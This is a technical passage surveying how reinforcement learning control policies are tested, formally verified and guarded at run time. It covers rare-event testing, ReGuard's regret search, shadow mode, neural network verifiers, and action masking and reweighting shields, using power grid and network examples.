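The tester has to know roughly where the failures are. Suppose that the agent is equally bad in heatwaves, which also make up 1% of weeks, but the test includes a heatwave only once in 10,000 runs. A test of 10,000 runs will almost certainly miss the heatwave failures and report half of the true rate. If it does catch one, that failure's weight of 100 pushes the estimate to about 50 times the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this problem, under-coverage, in tests of language models. A partial remedy is to draw some runs from the ordinary distribution, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does. If a tenth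 of the runs are ordinary, no weight can exceed 10. This limits how much one unexpected failure can distort the estimate, but the test is still likely to miss the heatwave failures.

Other searches aim only to find failures, without estimating how common they are. In search-based testing, the results of earlier runs guide the choice of later ones. *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on a testing tool, mentions genetic algorithms as one way to do this. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an early version, which its developers tried on agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros. An ordinary search program first plays the game by trying actions and backtracking whenever it reaches an unsafe state. Boundary states are the points on its successful route where a wrong action leads to certain failure. The tester then places the agent at or near each boundary state and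 records whether it avoids failure. On a grid, this might mean starting the agent with one line out of service and two others almost full.

The share of such tests that an agent fails does not estimate how often it will fail in use, because the tester chose the starting points for their difficulty. Passing every test is also weak evidence that the agent is safe. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) argues that a successful route can be hard to find and may not pass near every dangerous situation.

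A search can also find situations in which no policy could have succeeded, so a test oracle is needed to decide whether a failed test reveals a real defect. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) combines such an oracle with fuzzing. The fuzzer generates many runs and, when an action has several possible outcomes, favours those that seem closest to an unsafe state. After an unsafe run, the oracle goes back through the states and searches for a different policy that would have stayed safe whatever the outcomes. If one exists, the failure was avoidable, and the faulty decision is the one that took the agent from a state with a safe policy to a state that might have none.

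Suppose a grid collapses at 14:30. The oracle might show that a safe policy still existed at 14:10, and that splitting a substation then removed the last one. An engineer would know which decision to examine, even if the overload appeared later. In the experiments, the best version of the method found at least one faulty decision in 86% of unsafe runs, and in those runs it almost always found exactly one.

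These experiments used small planning puzzles and control tasks, such as stopping a truck before the end of a road. The oracle needs a model that lists every possible outcome of an action, and it treats unlikely outcomes the same as likely ones. On a grid where storms could in principle disconnect every line, no policy would be safe against all outcomes, so the oracle would not count any failure as a fault in the policy. Engineers would have to decide which combinations of outages a policy should withstand, much as the N−1 standard requires a grid to withstand the loss of a single element.

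### ReGuard and avoidable losses in communication networks

*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) compares a learned policy with conventional methods under the same conditions, to account for situations in which no method could do well. Its system, ReGuard, searches for conditions in which the policy does badly and another method does well. The paper applies ReGuard to three learned policies: Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streamed video; Sage, which sets how much data a sender has in transit; and Park, which assigns jobs to servers.

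Let $e$ be a scenario, meaning a sequence of network conditions over time, and let $J(\pi; e)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ in that scenario. The regret of the learned policy is

$$R(e) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} J(\pi'; e) - J(\pi; e),$$

where $\Pi$ is a set of reference policies. If the connection is down, every policy scores badly and the regret is small. Regret is large only if a reference policy copes with conditions that defeat the learned one.

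For Sage, the references are three conventional congestion controllers, Cubic, BBR and NewReno. ReGuard runs Sage and each reference on separate copies of the same emulated link. A second reinforcement learning agent tests Sage by changing the link's bandwidth and, in some configurations, its packet loss and delay. This agent gets a higher reward the further Sage falls behind the best reference. The operator limits the conditions, for example by setting a maximum loss rate, to keep the search within realistic scenarios. For Park, the search controls the size and timing of jobs, and the references are three simple rules for choosing a server.

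Hè and colleagues summarise the losses they found as 43% to 64% of the achievable performance, but their detailed results give such percentages only for Park, which lost 43% on average, and Sage, which lost 64%. Under normal conditions, Park lost 0.3% and Sage lost 1.7%. Random search also exposed a large loss in Sage, 41% on average, so an operator could have found the problem even with a crude search. The results for Pensieve use a logarithmic scale because long pauses in a video can make its score extremely bad. Its average performance gap was more than 5,000 times the gap under normal conditions.

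Pensieve's gap is also less clearly avoidable, because it is measured against a calculation that is given the bandwidth for the next few pieces of video and picks the best sequence of quality levels. No real policy has this information, so part of the gap comes from not knowing future bandwidth.

The scenarios revealed weaknesses. In one, the bandwidth dropped suddenly from 150 to 5 megabits per second, and Sage cut its congestion window from 261 packets to 11. Sage took more than nine seconds to get back to half its earlier window size, whereas BBR took 50 milliseconds. Park sent 76% of jobs to one slow server, compared with 6% under normal conditions, although at least one fast server was idle 98% of the time.

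### Run-time rules instead of retraining

ReGuard turns these comparisons into rules that correct the policy while it runs. At each step of a bad scenario, it compares the learned policy's action with the best reference's and labels the step "back off", "push harder" or "abstain". A rule-learning program then looks for simple conditions that predict the label, with thresholds taken from normal operation. One rule for Pensieve limits video to 750 kilobits per second when the buffer and a recent throughput reading are in the lowest 10% of normal values, a recent download delay is in the highest 5%, and the next piece of video is unusually large.

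If no rule applies, the policy's action stands. If one does, ReGuard moves Sage's action by a small fixed step. For Pensieve and Park, it chooses the permitted action that the policy scores highest. On scenarios that Hè and colleagues had not used to learn the rules, the first set of rules reduced the gap by 85% for Pensieve, 80% for Sage and 79% for Park. All three also did slightly better under normal conditions. Sage used about 50% of the 10 milliseconds available for each decision with the rules, and 41% without them.

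The rules were less consistent on scenarios from other search methods, removing 99% of Sage's gap in one set but only 22% of Pensieve's in another. Hè and colleagues also repeated the search against the protected policies and learned new rules from everything found so far. Over three rounds, the average gap the search found in Sage fell from 64% to 15%, then to 3.8%, where it stayed.

The obvious alternative is to train the policy further on the bad scenarios. Hè and colleagues tried both fine-tuning on scenarios from all the search methods and retraining on increasingly difficult conditions. The table gives the remaining gaps on a normalised scale. Lower is better, and numbers are comparable only within a column.

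| Version | Sage, normal | Sage, bad scenarios | Park, normal | Park, bad scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.009 | 0.288 | 0.0029 | 0.335 |
| With ReGuard's rules | 0.006 | 0.058 | 0.0023 | 0.091 |
| Fine-tuned on all scenarios | 0.136 | 0.141 | 0.0041 | 0.135 |
| Retrained on harder conditions | 0.148 | 0.155 | 0.0052 | 0.287 |

Fine-tuning halved Sage's gap in the bad scenarios but made its normal gap about 15 times as large. Such a side effect is to be expected when all of a policy's decisions share the same parameters. Fine-tuning Park removed more than half of its gap in the bad scenarios, with negligible damage to its normal performance. Retraining Pensieve on harder conditions roughly doubled its gap in the bad scenarios. An operator who tries fine-tuning should therefore repeat the normal tests as well as the ones the policy failed.

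### ReGuard's "certified" bound

Hè and colleagues describe ReGuard's result as a certified lower bound on the policy's worst-case regret. The worst scenario they found for Sage had a gap of 70%. Apart from measurement error, this proves that Sage's worst case is at least that bad, just as one failed week proves that a grid agent can fail. Any scenario gives such a lower bound, including one found by random search.

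Their theorem adds a limit on how much worse the true worst case can be. If $\tilde e$ is the scenario that the search returns and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of permitted scenarios, then

$$\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R(e) \le R(\tilde e) + \varepsilon + \delta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is how far the search fell short of the best scenario it could have found, and $\delta$ is how far the practical reference falls short of the best policy in $\Pi$ in the true worst case. If the two added up to 5 percentage points, a gap of 70% would mean that the worst case was at most 75%. But Hè and colleagues report no values for either, so the theorem gives no usable upper limit. They also state that they do not claim that every search algorithm of this kind meets the assumption about $\varepsilon$.

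The search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case gap, which matters most after the rules are in place. It finds an average gap of only 3.8% in the protected Sage, but an operator can't conclude from this that the worst case is mild, because the search could have missed a scenario with a gap of 60%. The improvement is good evidence that the rules removed the weaknesses this search can detect. Ruling out all others would take a proof over all permitted inputs.

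The bound also depends on the three conventional controllers used as references. If all three handle a scenario badly, ReGuard reports a small regret even if a better method would have done well. The search looks for the worst scenario, not a typical one, so a gap of 70% does not measure how often an operator would encounter it.

### Shadow mode and limited rollout

All of these tests rely on a simulator or an emulator. Jang and colleagues recommend following them with shadow mode, in which the policy receives live observations and computes actions, but the existing controller or the control-room staff still decide which actions to take. The operator records the policy's proposed actions and compares them with those taken.

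Shadow mode can reveal faults that don't appear in a simulator, such as missing measurements, readings outside the range of the training data, or decisions that arrive too late. It also shows how often the policy would have acted differently from the staff and whether it would have broken any rules. If the policy is stochastic, the operator should record the probability of every action as well as the action drawn, because a short trial may never draw a rare, harmful action.

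The record doesn't show what would have happened after an action that nobody took. Suppose that at 14:00 the agent proposes splitting a substation and the engineer does nothing. The observation at 14:05 is the result of doing nothing, so the agent bases its next proposal on a grid that its own choice would have changed. Hè and colleagues make the same point about data networks, where each action changes the queues and losses that the policy observes next. Even if an agent agreed with the engineer 99% of the time, independently at each step, it would have only a 5.5% chance of agreeing on all 288 decisions in a day.

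Shadow mode can make a policy look better than it is because the staff keep the grid in good condition, so the agent never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. It can also make a policy look worse than it is if the agent would have prevented a problem that the staff allowed to develop. An engineer can load a recorded state into a simulator and try the proposed action there, but the result is only as reliable as the simulator.

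A limited rollout produces real consequences while restricting what the policy controls. The operator lets it run a small part of the network, act only at certain hours, or take only certain actions, and extends its control if the results are good. A mobile operator might start with a few base stations. On a power grid, where a local action can overload distant lines, the operator could restrict the agent to a few substations whose reconfigurations engineers have already checked, with a fallback controller ready to take over. If staff must approve each action, the trial shows the consequences only of the actions they approve.

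Real operation accumulates evidence slowly. If failures on different days are independent, 90 days without a failure support a daily failure rate below 2.5% at 90% confidence, and a full year supports one below 0.63%. Ninety days in summer are weak evidence about a winter peak. A small trial can also miss effects that appear only at scale. If one sender on a shared link uses a new, aggressive policy, it may do well because the others slow down, but if every sender uses it, they may fill the queues together. The operator therefore needs a new period of observation each time it extends the trial. Retraining also resets the count to zero, because the earlier days tested the old policy.

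## Proving properties of a trained policy

A grid agent can receive observations that never came up in testing, however long the simulation ran, because loadings and wind output vary continuously. Formal verification can cover all of these observations. A program called a verifier works directly on the neural network's weights and tries to prove a statement about every observation in a range, such as "while this line is between 80% and 120% of its limit, the agent never opens it".

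### What a verifier receives and returns

The engineer gives the verifier the neural network, a range of inputs and a condition that describes bad outputs. As Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) explain in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, the verifier then searches the range for an input that produces a bad output. If it establishes that no such input exists, it has proved the property. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample, which the engineer can feed into the network to confirm the fault. The verifier may also run out of time, which leaves the property undecided.

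Most verifiers work best on neural networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Suppose a very small neural network has one input, the loading $x$ of a line as a fraction of its limit, and one ReLU unit $h$. Its output $m$ is the logit for opening the line minus the logit for doing nothing:

$$h = \max(0,\; x - 1), \qquad m = 4h - x + 0.1.$$

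With sampling switched off, the agent opens the line if $m$ is positive. The engineer wants a proof that the agent never opens the line for loadings between 0.8 and 1.2.

The simplest method, interval bounds, computes the range of each operation's output in turn through the neural network. If $x$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, $h$ lies between 0 and 0.2, so $m$ is at most $4 \times 0.2 - 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.1$. This bound is above zero, so it does not prove the property. It is too high because it combines the highest $h$, which requires a loading of 1.2, with a loading of 0.8. Splitting the range at 1.0 reduces this error. In the lower half, $h$ is always 0 and $m$ is at most −0.7. In the upper half, $m$ is at most $0.8 - 1.0 + 0.1 = -0.1$. Both bounds are negative, which completes the proof.

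If the engineer extends the range to 1.4, the property is false. At a loading of 1.4, $h$ is 0.4 and $m$ is 0.3, so the agent opens the line.

The split at 1.0 worked well because the ReLU unit switches on there. A neural network with $n$ such units has up to $2^n$ combinations of units that are on and off. Verifiers rule out most combinations without examining them one by one, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case. Zangooei and colleagues compare three kinds of verifier. Alpha-Beta-CROWN computes bounds and splits the range as in the example, but its bounds are tighter. Marabou combines logical case analysis with linear constraints. Mixed-integer programming represents each undecided unit by a variable that is 0 or 1 and passes the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser.

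### Point properties and sequences of decisions

Eliyahu and colleagues built a tool called whiRL and applied it to Pensieve, the video-streaming policy; Aurora, which controls the sending rate on an internet connection; and DeepRM, which assigns jobs to a computing cluster. For each property, they described a situation in which the right behaviour was obvious. For example, Aurora should lower its rate if delay is near its minimum but at least half of the packets are lost. Within seconds, whiRL found a case where Aurora kept its rate unchanged. DeepRM failed three of its four properties on a single decision, including two that forbid starting a job when no capacity is free.

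Zangooei and colleagues call these point properties, because an engineer has to choose each situation and the action to check. The label doesn't quite fit whiRL, whose conditions can cover a range, such as any loss rate above one half in the Aurora example. Still, each property covers only one kind of extreme situation, which someone has to think of in advance.

Unlike most verifiers, whiRL can also check several decisions in a row. It joins $k$ copies of the neural network and adds constraints on how one observation can follow another. For instance, Aurora observes its last ten steps, so nine of the ten entries in its next observation are already fixed. The computation required rises steeply with $k$, because $k$ copies of a network with $n$ units have up to $2^{kn}$ combinations of unit states.

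These longer checks exposed faults that checking a single decision would miss. On a connection with minimal delay and no losses, Aurora could keep lowering its rate to the minimum and then stay there. Pensieve could download every new piece of a short video at the lowest quality even on a fast connection, and whiRL found such runs at every length from two to eight steps.

The tool found no repeating cycle of up to eight steps in which Aurora suffered heavy losses without ever lowering its rate. Checks of up to three steps took seconds, those of seven or eight took hours, and longer ones timed out after 24 hours. Eliyahu and colleagues warn against reading too much into the failures, because they had to modify the policies first. They replaced Aurora's tanh units with ReLU units and retrained it, and they made Pensieve and DeepRM deterministic.

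### Properties over a whole range of inputs

Zangooei and colleagues avoid having to choose situations one at a time. Their symbolic properties compare the policy's action for an observation $x$ with its action for a slightly different observation $x + s$:

$$f\big(\pi(x),\, \pi(x+s)\big) \le d \quad \text{for all } x \in X \text{ and all } s \text{ with } l_i \le s_i \le u_i.$$

$X$ is the range of observations to cover, $l_i$ and $u_i$ limit the change in input $i$, $f$ compares the two actions, and $d$ is the tolerance. The engineer needs to know only how the two actions should relate, not the right action for any observation.

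Robustness means that small errors in the measurements should not change the action much. Every input may move by up to $\epsilon$ in either direction, and the size of the change in the action is limited:

$$-\epsilon \le s_i \le \epsilon \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad |\pi(x) - \pi(x+s)| \le d.$$

Monotonicity means that the action should move in the expected direction. If a faster connection should never lead to much lower video quality, only the throughput input $i$ may rise, and the drop in quality is limited:

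$$0 \le s_i \le \epsilon_i, \quad s_j = 0 \;\text{ for } j \ne i, \qquad \pi(x) - \pi(x+s) \le d.$$

A robustness property must allow some tolerance, because a greedy policy's action changes abruptly wherever its top two logits swap order. Without it, only a policy that always takes the same action could pass. Such a policy would also pass every monotonicity check, so, as Zangooei and colleagues point out, these properties are useful only for policies that already perform well.

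To check a property, their tool, diffRL, joins two copies of the policy, one receiving $x$ and the other $x + s$. Existing verifiers cannot easily handle the choice of the highest logit when the winning action depends on $x$. The tool therefore lists every pair of actions that would break the property and runs a separate query for each. For a forbidden pair $(i, j)$, the verifier looks for a permitted $x$ and $s$ such that

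$$L_i(x) \ge L_t(x) \quad\text{and}\quad L_j(x+s) \ge L_t(x+s) \quad \text{for every action } t,$$

where $L_t$ is the logit of action $t$. Pensieve chooses among six quality levels. If a faster connection may lower the quality by at most two levels, six pairs are forbidden, such as going from the highest level to the lowest. Robustness forbids the same jumps in both directions, which makes 12. The property holds if the verifier proves every forbidden pair impossible, and it fails if even one is possible. The split involves no approximation.

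### Results for video, radio and congestion control

Zangooei and colleagues gave the verifiers ten minutes per query and allowed inputs to change by up to 0.01. They trained two versions of Pensieve, with 103,174 and 27,142 parameters. Both earned nearly the same reward, but the smaller one had about 45% fewer undecided queries. A designer who wants proofs should therefore start with the smallest neural network that performs well. The verifiers settled most queries when each input stayed within the middle 60% to 80% of its range, but many more queries timed out when inputs could span the full range. Even at the end of training, the larger version could still sometimes respond to a faster connection by lowering the video quality by three levels or more.

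CMARS allocates blocks of radio capacity to a slice of a mobile network. The table gives the robustness results from mixed-integer programming for four versions, which differ in their numbers of hidden layers and possible allocations. An allocation may change by at most 7 blocks in the versions with 15 possible allocations and by at most 15 blocks in those with 30.

| Version of CMARS | Forbidden pairs | Proved impossible | Found possible | Undecided |
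|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 15 options | 56 | 42 | 14 | 0 |
| 2 layers, 30 options | 210 | 208 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 layers, 15 options | 56 | 0 | 24 | 32 |
| 3 layers, 30 options | 210 | 189 | 4 | 17 |

All four versions fail because a single possible pair breaks the property. The second row does not mean that the policy is 99% robust, since the count of pairs does not show how often such jumps would happen.

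One of the two jumps in that row is alarming. On a lightly loaded network, changing the inputs by 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the allocation from 3 blocks to 29. In the version with two layers and 15 options, a small change cut the allocation from 9 blocks to 1 while queues were half full and the slice had recently missed its service targets. Ordinary tests would be unlikely to find either case.

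The results also depended on the verifier. For the version with three layers and 15 options, Marabou found 41 possible pairs and mixed-integer programming found 24. With two layers, Marabou left 31 of the 56 pairs undecided, whereas mixed-integer programming settled them all. For the larger Pensieve, about 60% of the queries that had an answer could be settled by only one of the two verifiers tried. Running several verifiers makes sense because a proof or a confirmed counterexample from any one of them is enough to settle a query.

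For Aurora, all three verifiers proved all three properties within the middle 70% of each input's range. Over the full range, mixed-integer programming refuted all three, and the other two verifiers ran out of time. This version of Aurora has nine inputs, so the proofs cover only $0.7^9$, or about 4%, of the full input volume. They also leave out extreme readings, when an operator most needs the agent to behave well.

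Aurora draws its rate changes from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, so Zangooei and colleagues checked the means. They defined a violation as a mean that moves from at least 0.25, a tendency to raise the rate, to −0.25 or below. Aurora then has at least a 48% chance of drawing an increase before the change and a decrease after it. But a proof about the mean cannot rule out such reversals, because even if the mean stayed at 0.25, two independent draws would give an increase followed by a decrease 21% of the time.

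### The probability of failure under a stochastic policy

If an agent samples from a full softmax, every action keeps some probability, so the statement "the agent never opens this line" is false for every observation. It is more useful to prove a bound on the probability that the agent reaches an unsafe state within a certain number of steps. Eliyahu and colleagues left stochastic policies to future work, and Zangooei and colleagues also left action probabilities open, because softmax is hard to express in the piecewise-linear form that verifiers handle.

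Bacci and Parker developed a method for policies that sample from a softmax. They assume that the engineer has a model $E$ of the environment in which each action has one definite result, so that all randomness comes from the policy. The probability of failing within $k$ steps from state $s$ is then

$$p_k(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\; p_{k-1}\big(E(s,a)\big),$$

where $p_k$ is 1 in every unsafe state and $p_0$ is 0 in every other state. For one starting state this is a finite calculation, but the operator needs a bound for infinitely many. Bacci and Parker therefore group similar states into regions and work out the worst case for each region.

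They begin by bounding the action probabilities. For each action, mixed-integer programming finds the lowest logit $l_i$ and the highest logit $u_i$ anywhere in the region. The probability of action $j$ can be no higher than if its own logit were at its maximum and all the others at their minimum:

$$\pi_U(a_j) = \frac{e^{u_j}}{e^{u_j} + \sum_{i \ne j} e^{l_i}}.$$

Swapping the maxima and minima gives the lower bound. In the running example, the logits were 2.0 for doing nothing, 1.0 for splitting the substation and −3.0 for opening a line. If each can vary by up to 0.5 in either direction across a region, the probability of opening a line lies between 0.18% and 1.32%. The true range may be narrower, because the extreme logits need not occur at the same observation.

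Next, the method connects the regions. For each region and action, the model of the environment gives a new region large enough to contain every possible result. Each connection has a range of probabilities instead of a single number, which makes the structure an interval Markov decision process. The calculation works backwards from the last step and always assumes the most harmful probabilities the ranges allow.

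Suppose that opening a line leads straight to failure, that splitting the substation is safe for the remaining steps, and that doing nothing leads to a region with a failure probability of at most 2%. In the worst case, the policy opens a line with its maximum probability of 1.32% and splits the substation with its minimum probability of 11.9%, which leaves 86.8% for doing nothing. The failure probability is then at most $0.0132 + 0.868 \times 0.02$, or about 3.1%. Bacci and Parker prove that a bound calculated this way is never below the true failure probability for any state in the region.

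Large regions give bounds that are too loose to be useful. If the range of any action's probability is wider than a chosen threshold, the method samples 1,000 states to find a cut that separates high probabilities from low ones, and divides the region there. It keeps dividing regions until every range is within the threshold. Smaller regions give tighter bounds but increase computation time.

Bacci and Parker tried this on three small control tasks, using neural networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. In one task, a car's cruise control must avoid hitting the car ahead. The upper bound on the probability of a collision within seven steps ranged from 3.1% to 62%, depending on the shape and size of the regions and on whether the method merged overlapping ones. The tightest bound took about two and a half hours to compute, and the loosest took half an hour. A high bound may therefore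 reflect a coarse calculation more than a dangerous policy. In a pendulum-balancing task, the bound on the probability of failure within six steps was 5.7%.

On the third task, keeping a ball bouncing for 20 steps, the best bound on the chance of failure was zero. Under a softmax policy, that chance can be exactly zero only if no sequence of actions could lead to failure within 20 steps. So either the bound was rounded, or any other policy would have been just as safe over that period.

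These were roughly the longest periods the method could handle within three hours. For a grid agent that acts every five minutes, seven steps would cover 35 minutes. If the chance of failure in each 35-minute period were 3.1%, the chance of at least one failure in a day would be about 73%.

Deterministic policies can need the same kind of analysis if equipment is unreliable. Bacci and Parker's earlier paper, *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied deterministic agents whose actions had a 20% chance of being carried out twice. An ordinary Markov decision process was enough because each probability was known exactly. Even so, seven steps of a pendulum task produced about 225,000 regions.

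### Later methods

Some later methods provide high confidence rather than certainty. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes one that bounds the probability of an unsafe action when measurements are uncertain, without assuming a particular kind of noise. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to policies with memory, whose actions depend on an internal state as well as the current observation. Its method samples internal states that the trained policy can reach and estimates how often bad behaviour follows, with a statistical limit on the error. It can handle policies that exact methods cannot, but like ordinary testing, it can miss rare bad behaviour.

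Other work aims to prove safety for runs of any length. One way is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves. If no unsafe state meets the condition, the agent can never reach one. Another is k-induction, which proves that the first $k$ steps are safe and that any $k$ safe steps in a row lead to another safe one. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds both to whiRL, using invariants for Aurora and DeepRM and k-induction for Aurora and Pensieve. These techniques suit deterministic policies best. If an agent samples from a full softmax, an invariant has to hold after every available action, so the proof would hardly depend on what the agent had learned.

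### From one decision to a whole network

Marzari and colleagues regard the tools for checking single decisions as the most mature, but warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still fail over a long run. For example, a verifier might prove that no single action of a grid agent raises a line's loading by more than two percentage points, but eight such actions in a row could still overload the line by raising its loading from 85% to 101%.

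A proof about the whole sequence needs a model of how the network responds. For a data connection, whiRL can use a loose model that allows some behavior the real network could never produce. A proof based on such a model is still valid, but a counterexample may be impossible in reality. A grid is much harder to model because the power-flow equations are nonlinear and thousands of loads and generators change at once. Almost any policy will appear able to cause an overload if the model is too loose, and the proof won't cover important factors that the model leaves out, such as voltage control. The ReGuard paper describes formal analysis as impractical for closed loops of this kind.

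Large action sets are a further obstacle. Pensieve's six actions form 30 ordered pairs of different actions, but a substation with 55 possible reconfigurations has 2,970 such pairs, and one with 65,000 has more than four billion. Substation layouts also have no natural order, so engineers would have to decide which changes count as too large. Zangooei and colleagues leave unordered actions to future work. None of the proofs described here covers a power grid or a railway.

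Every proof applies to one set of weights, so it no longer applies after retraining. Zangooei and colleagues found that some Pensieve queries a verifier had proved safe became unsafe after more training. The operator therefore has to rerun every check on each new version, which is easy to automate. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest using a fixed list of properties as an acceptance test during training. When they tried this on Aurora, the two properties that the final policy satisfied already held after the first of seven rounds of training, and the other two never held. More training of the same kind would probably not have made them hold, so the designer would have to change the reward or override the policy in the situations where they fail.

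## Removing or correcting forbidden actions

An engineer who knows which actions are permitted in a state can override a policy without retraining it. This knowledge may come from a written rule or from calculating several steps ahead. Masking gives forbidden actions zero probability before the policy samples an action. Reweighting lowers the probability of actions that are likely to be unsafe. Projection lets the policy sample as usual, then replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one.

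The table applies all three to the agent's probabilities at 14:00. It assumes that opening the line is forbidden, that the three actions are safe with probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.10, and that the engineer has named doing nothing as the replacement for opening the line.

| Action | Original policy | Masking | Reweighting | Replacement after the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 72.7% | 73.1% | 74.9% | 73.2% |
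| Split substation | 26.8% | 26.9% | 25.0% | 26.8% |
| Open line | 0.49% | 0% | 0.05% | 0% |

### Masking

To mask an action, the program sets that action's logit to minus infinity before applying softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so only the exponentials for doing nothing (7.39) and splitting the substation (2.72) remain. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 73.1% and 26.9%. Masking also works when the agent doesn't sample, because it then takes the permitted action with the highest logit. Some masks are easy to compute. For example, the rule that an agent cannot change the same substation again for three steps needs only a counter.

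*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proves that training with a mask still follows a correct policy gradient. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, so the masked probabilities still vary smoothly with the parameters. The gradient for a forbidden action's logit is zero because the mask has replaced that logit with a constant. If the agent splits the substation and the result is one unit better than average, an update with a step size of 1 raises the logit for splitting by 0.73, lowers the logit for doing nothing by 0.73, and leaves the logit for opening the line at −3.0.

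The agent therefore does not learn to avoid the forbidden action. If the engineer removed the mask after this update, the agent would open the line in 0.54% of its draws, slightly more often than before.

Huang and Ontañón measured this effect in a simple strategy game where a worker gathers resources. The agent has to select a unit to command, and on the largest map a random selection is valid only 0.35% of the time. Agents trained with a mask scored 40 on every map. When the researchers removed the mask after training, the average score fell to 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the largest. On the largest map, the agent selected an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. The game ignores invalid commands, but a grid would carry out a forbidden one, so an operator has to keep the mask on whenever the policy runs.

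Penalizing each invalid action, the usual alternative to masking, worked only on the smallest map. On the three larger maps, agents trained with penalties mostly learned to avoid invalid actions but averaged at most 1 point out of 40. These results are a strong argument for masking where a substation has thousands of possible reconfigurations and only a few are available.

A common mistake is to sample actions from the masked probabilities but compute the gradient from the original ones. Training then updates a different policy from the one that chooses actions. In the game, this made the policy change much more at each update, and agents on the largest map needed 49% of the training time to reach the target score, compared with 18% for correct masking. The mistake is easy to miss because these agents scored at least as well as the others on the three smaller maps.

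Masking can be extended to continuous actions by mapping the policy's whole output range onto the permitted range. Suppose a generator's orders normally run from −1 to 1, but at 14:00 any order above 0.7 would overload a line. The program converts an output $a$ into the order

$$a' = -1 + \frac{a+1}{2}\,\big(0.7 - (-1)\big).$$

The conversion turns an output of 0.8 into an order of 0.53, and an output of 1 into an order of 0.7. It also changes permitted outputs, turning 0.4 into 0.19, so the agent has to train with the conversion in place.

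Intervals are too crude when a limit involves several quantities at once. If two generators feed the same line and their orders may total at most 1, capping each at 0.5 would enforce the limit but also rule out the harmless pair 0.9 and 0.1. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) extends masking to more general sets that can express such joint limits, and demonstrates it on four benchmark tasks. One of the permitted sets represents a limited power supply.

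### Reweighting by the chance of safety

Masking needs a yes or no for every action, but an engineer may know only that an action is probably safe. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, multiply each action's probability by the chance that the action is safe and then renormalise:

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\;\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s, a')\;\pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

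If every safety probability is 0 or 1, this is the same as masking. In the example, the probability of opening the line falls from 0.49% to 0.05%. Over 288 draws, the chance of at least one opening falls from 76% to about 14%, which may still be far too high.

The chance that a single draw is safe rises only from 96.2% to 96.7%. Most of the danger in this example comes from splitting the substation. The agent still does this in a quarter of its draws, and it is unsafe one time in ten.

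Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never makes a decision less safe. Let $q$ be the safety probability of the action that the agent draws. Its average is $\mathbb{E}[q]$ under the original policy, and under the reweighted policy it is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[q^2]}{\mathbb{E}[q]} = \mathbb{E}[q] + \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\mathbb{E}[q]}.$$

The variance cannot be negative, so the average cannot fall. But if all available actions are equally dangerous, the variance is zero and reweighting changes nothing. A policy's high probability for a dangerous action can also outweigh the safety estimates. If the policy gives 99% probability to an action that is safe 10% of the time and 1% to an action that is safe 99% of the time, the reweighted policy still takes the dangerous action 91% of the time.

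The safety probabilities come from a short program of logical rules that people write. In one example, a car's sensors give a 0.8 chance of an obstacle ahead, and a rule gives a 0.9 chance of a crash if the car accelerates towards one. Accelerating is then safe with probability $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$. An engineer can read and change these rules. The training algorithm can also differentiate through them, so it optimises the reweighted policy directly. An extra loss penalises policies that are likely to be unsafe.

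Yang and colleagues tested the method on three simple games, with five training runs per setting. Under noisy sensors, an agent using the method committed 51% fewer violations than an unprotected agent, which still leaves about half of them, and 24.5% fewer than an agent with a shield that rejects actions outright. It also scored slightly higher than both.

These safety probabilities normally cover only the next step. In one of the games, looking three steps ahead reduced violations by about 30%, but the time to evaluate the rules rose from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. At four steps it was 27 seconds. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid this cost by reweighting whole sequences of moves, such as driving to the next junction. A neural network learns to estimate

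$$P(\text{safe} \mid s, o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t} P(\text{safe} \mid s_t, a_t)\right],$$

the average over possible runs of sequence $o$ of the product of the one-step safety probabilities. Ten steps that are each 99% safe give about 90%.

In a simulated town where the agent's previous move was repeated 30% of the time, this method had 98% fewer violations than one-step reweighting when the estimator was trained beforehand, and 75% fewer when it was trained alongside the policy. The experiments assumed correct rules and error-free sensors, and engineers had defined the sequences in advance. The estimate comes from a neural network, so part of the safeguard is as hard to inspect as the policy.

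Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply reweighting to several agents. They state that the reweighted policies are guaranteed to be safer in expectation than the originals, but not to be safe at each step. They also define joint safety as each agent being safe by its own rules. Two grid agents can therefore each shift a permitted amount of power onto the same line and together overload it, unless their rules account for the other agent.

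### Projection

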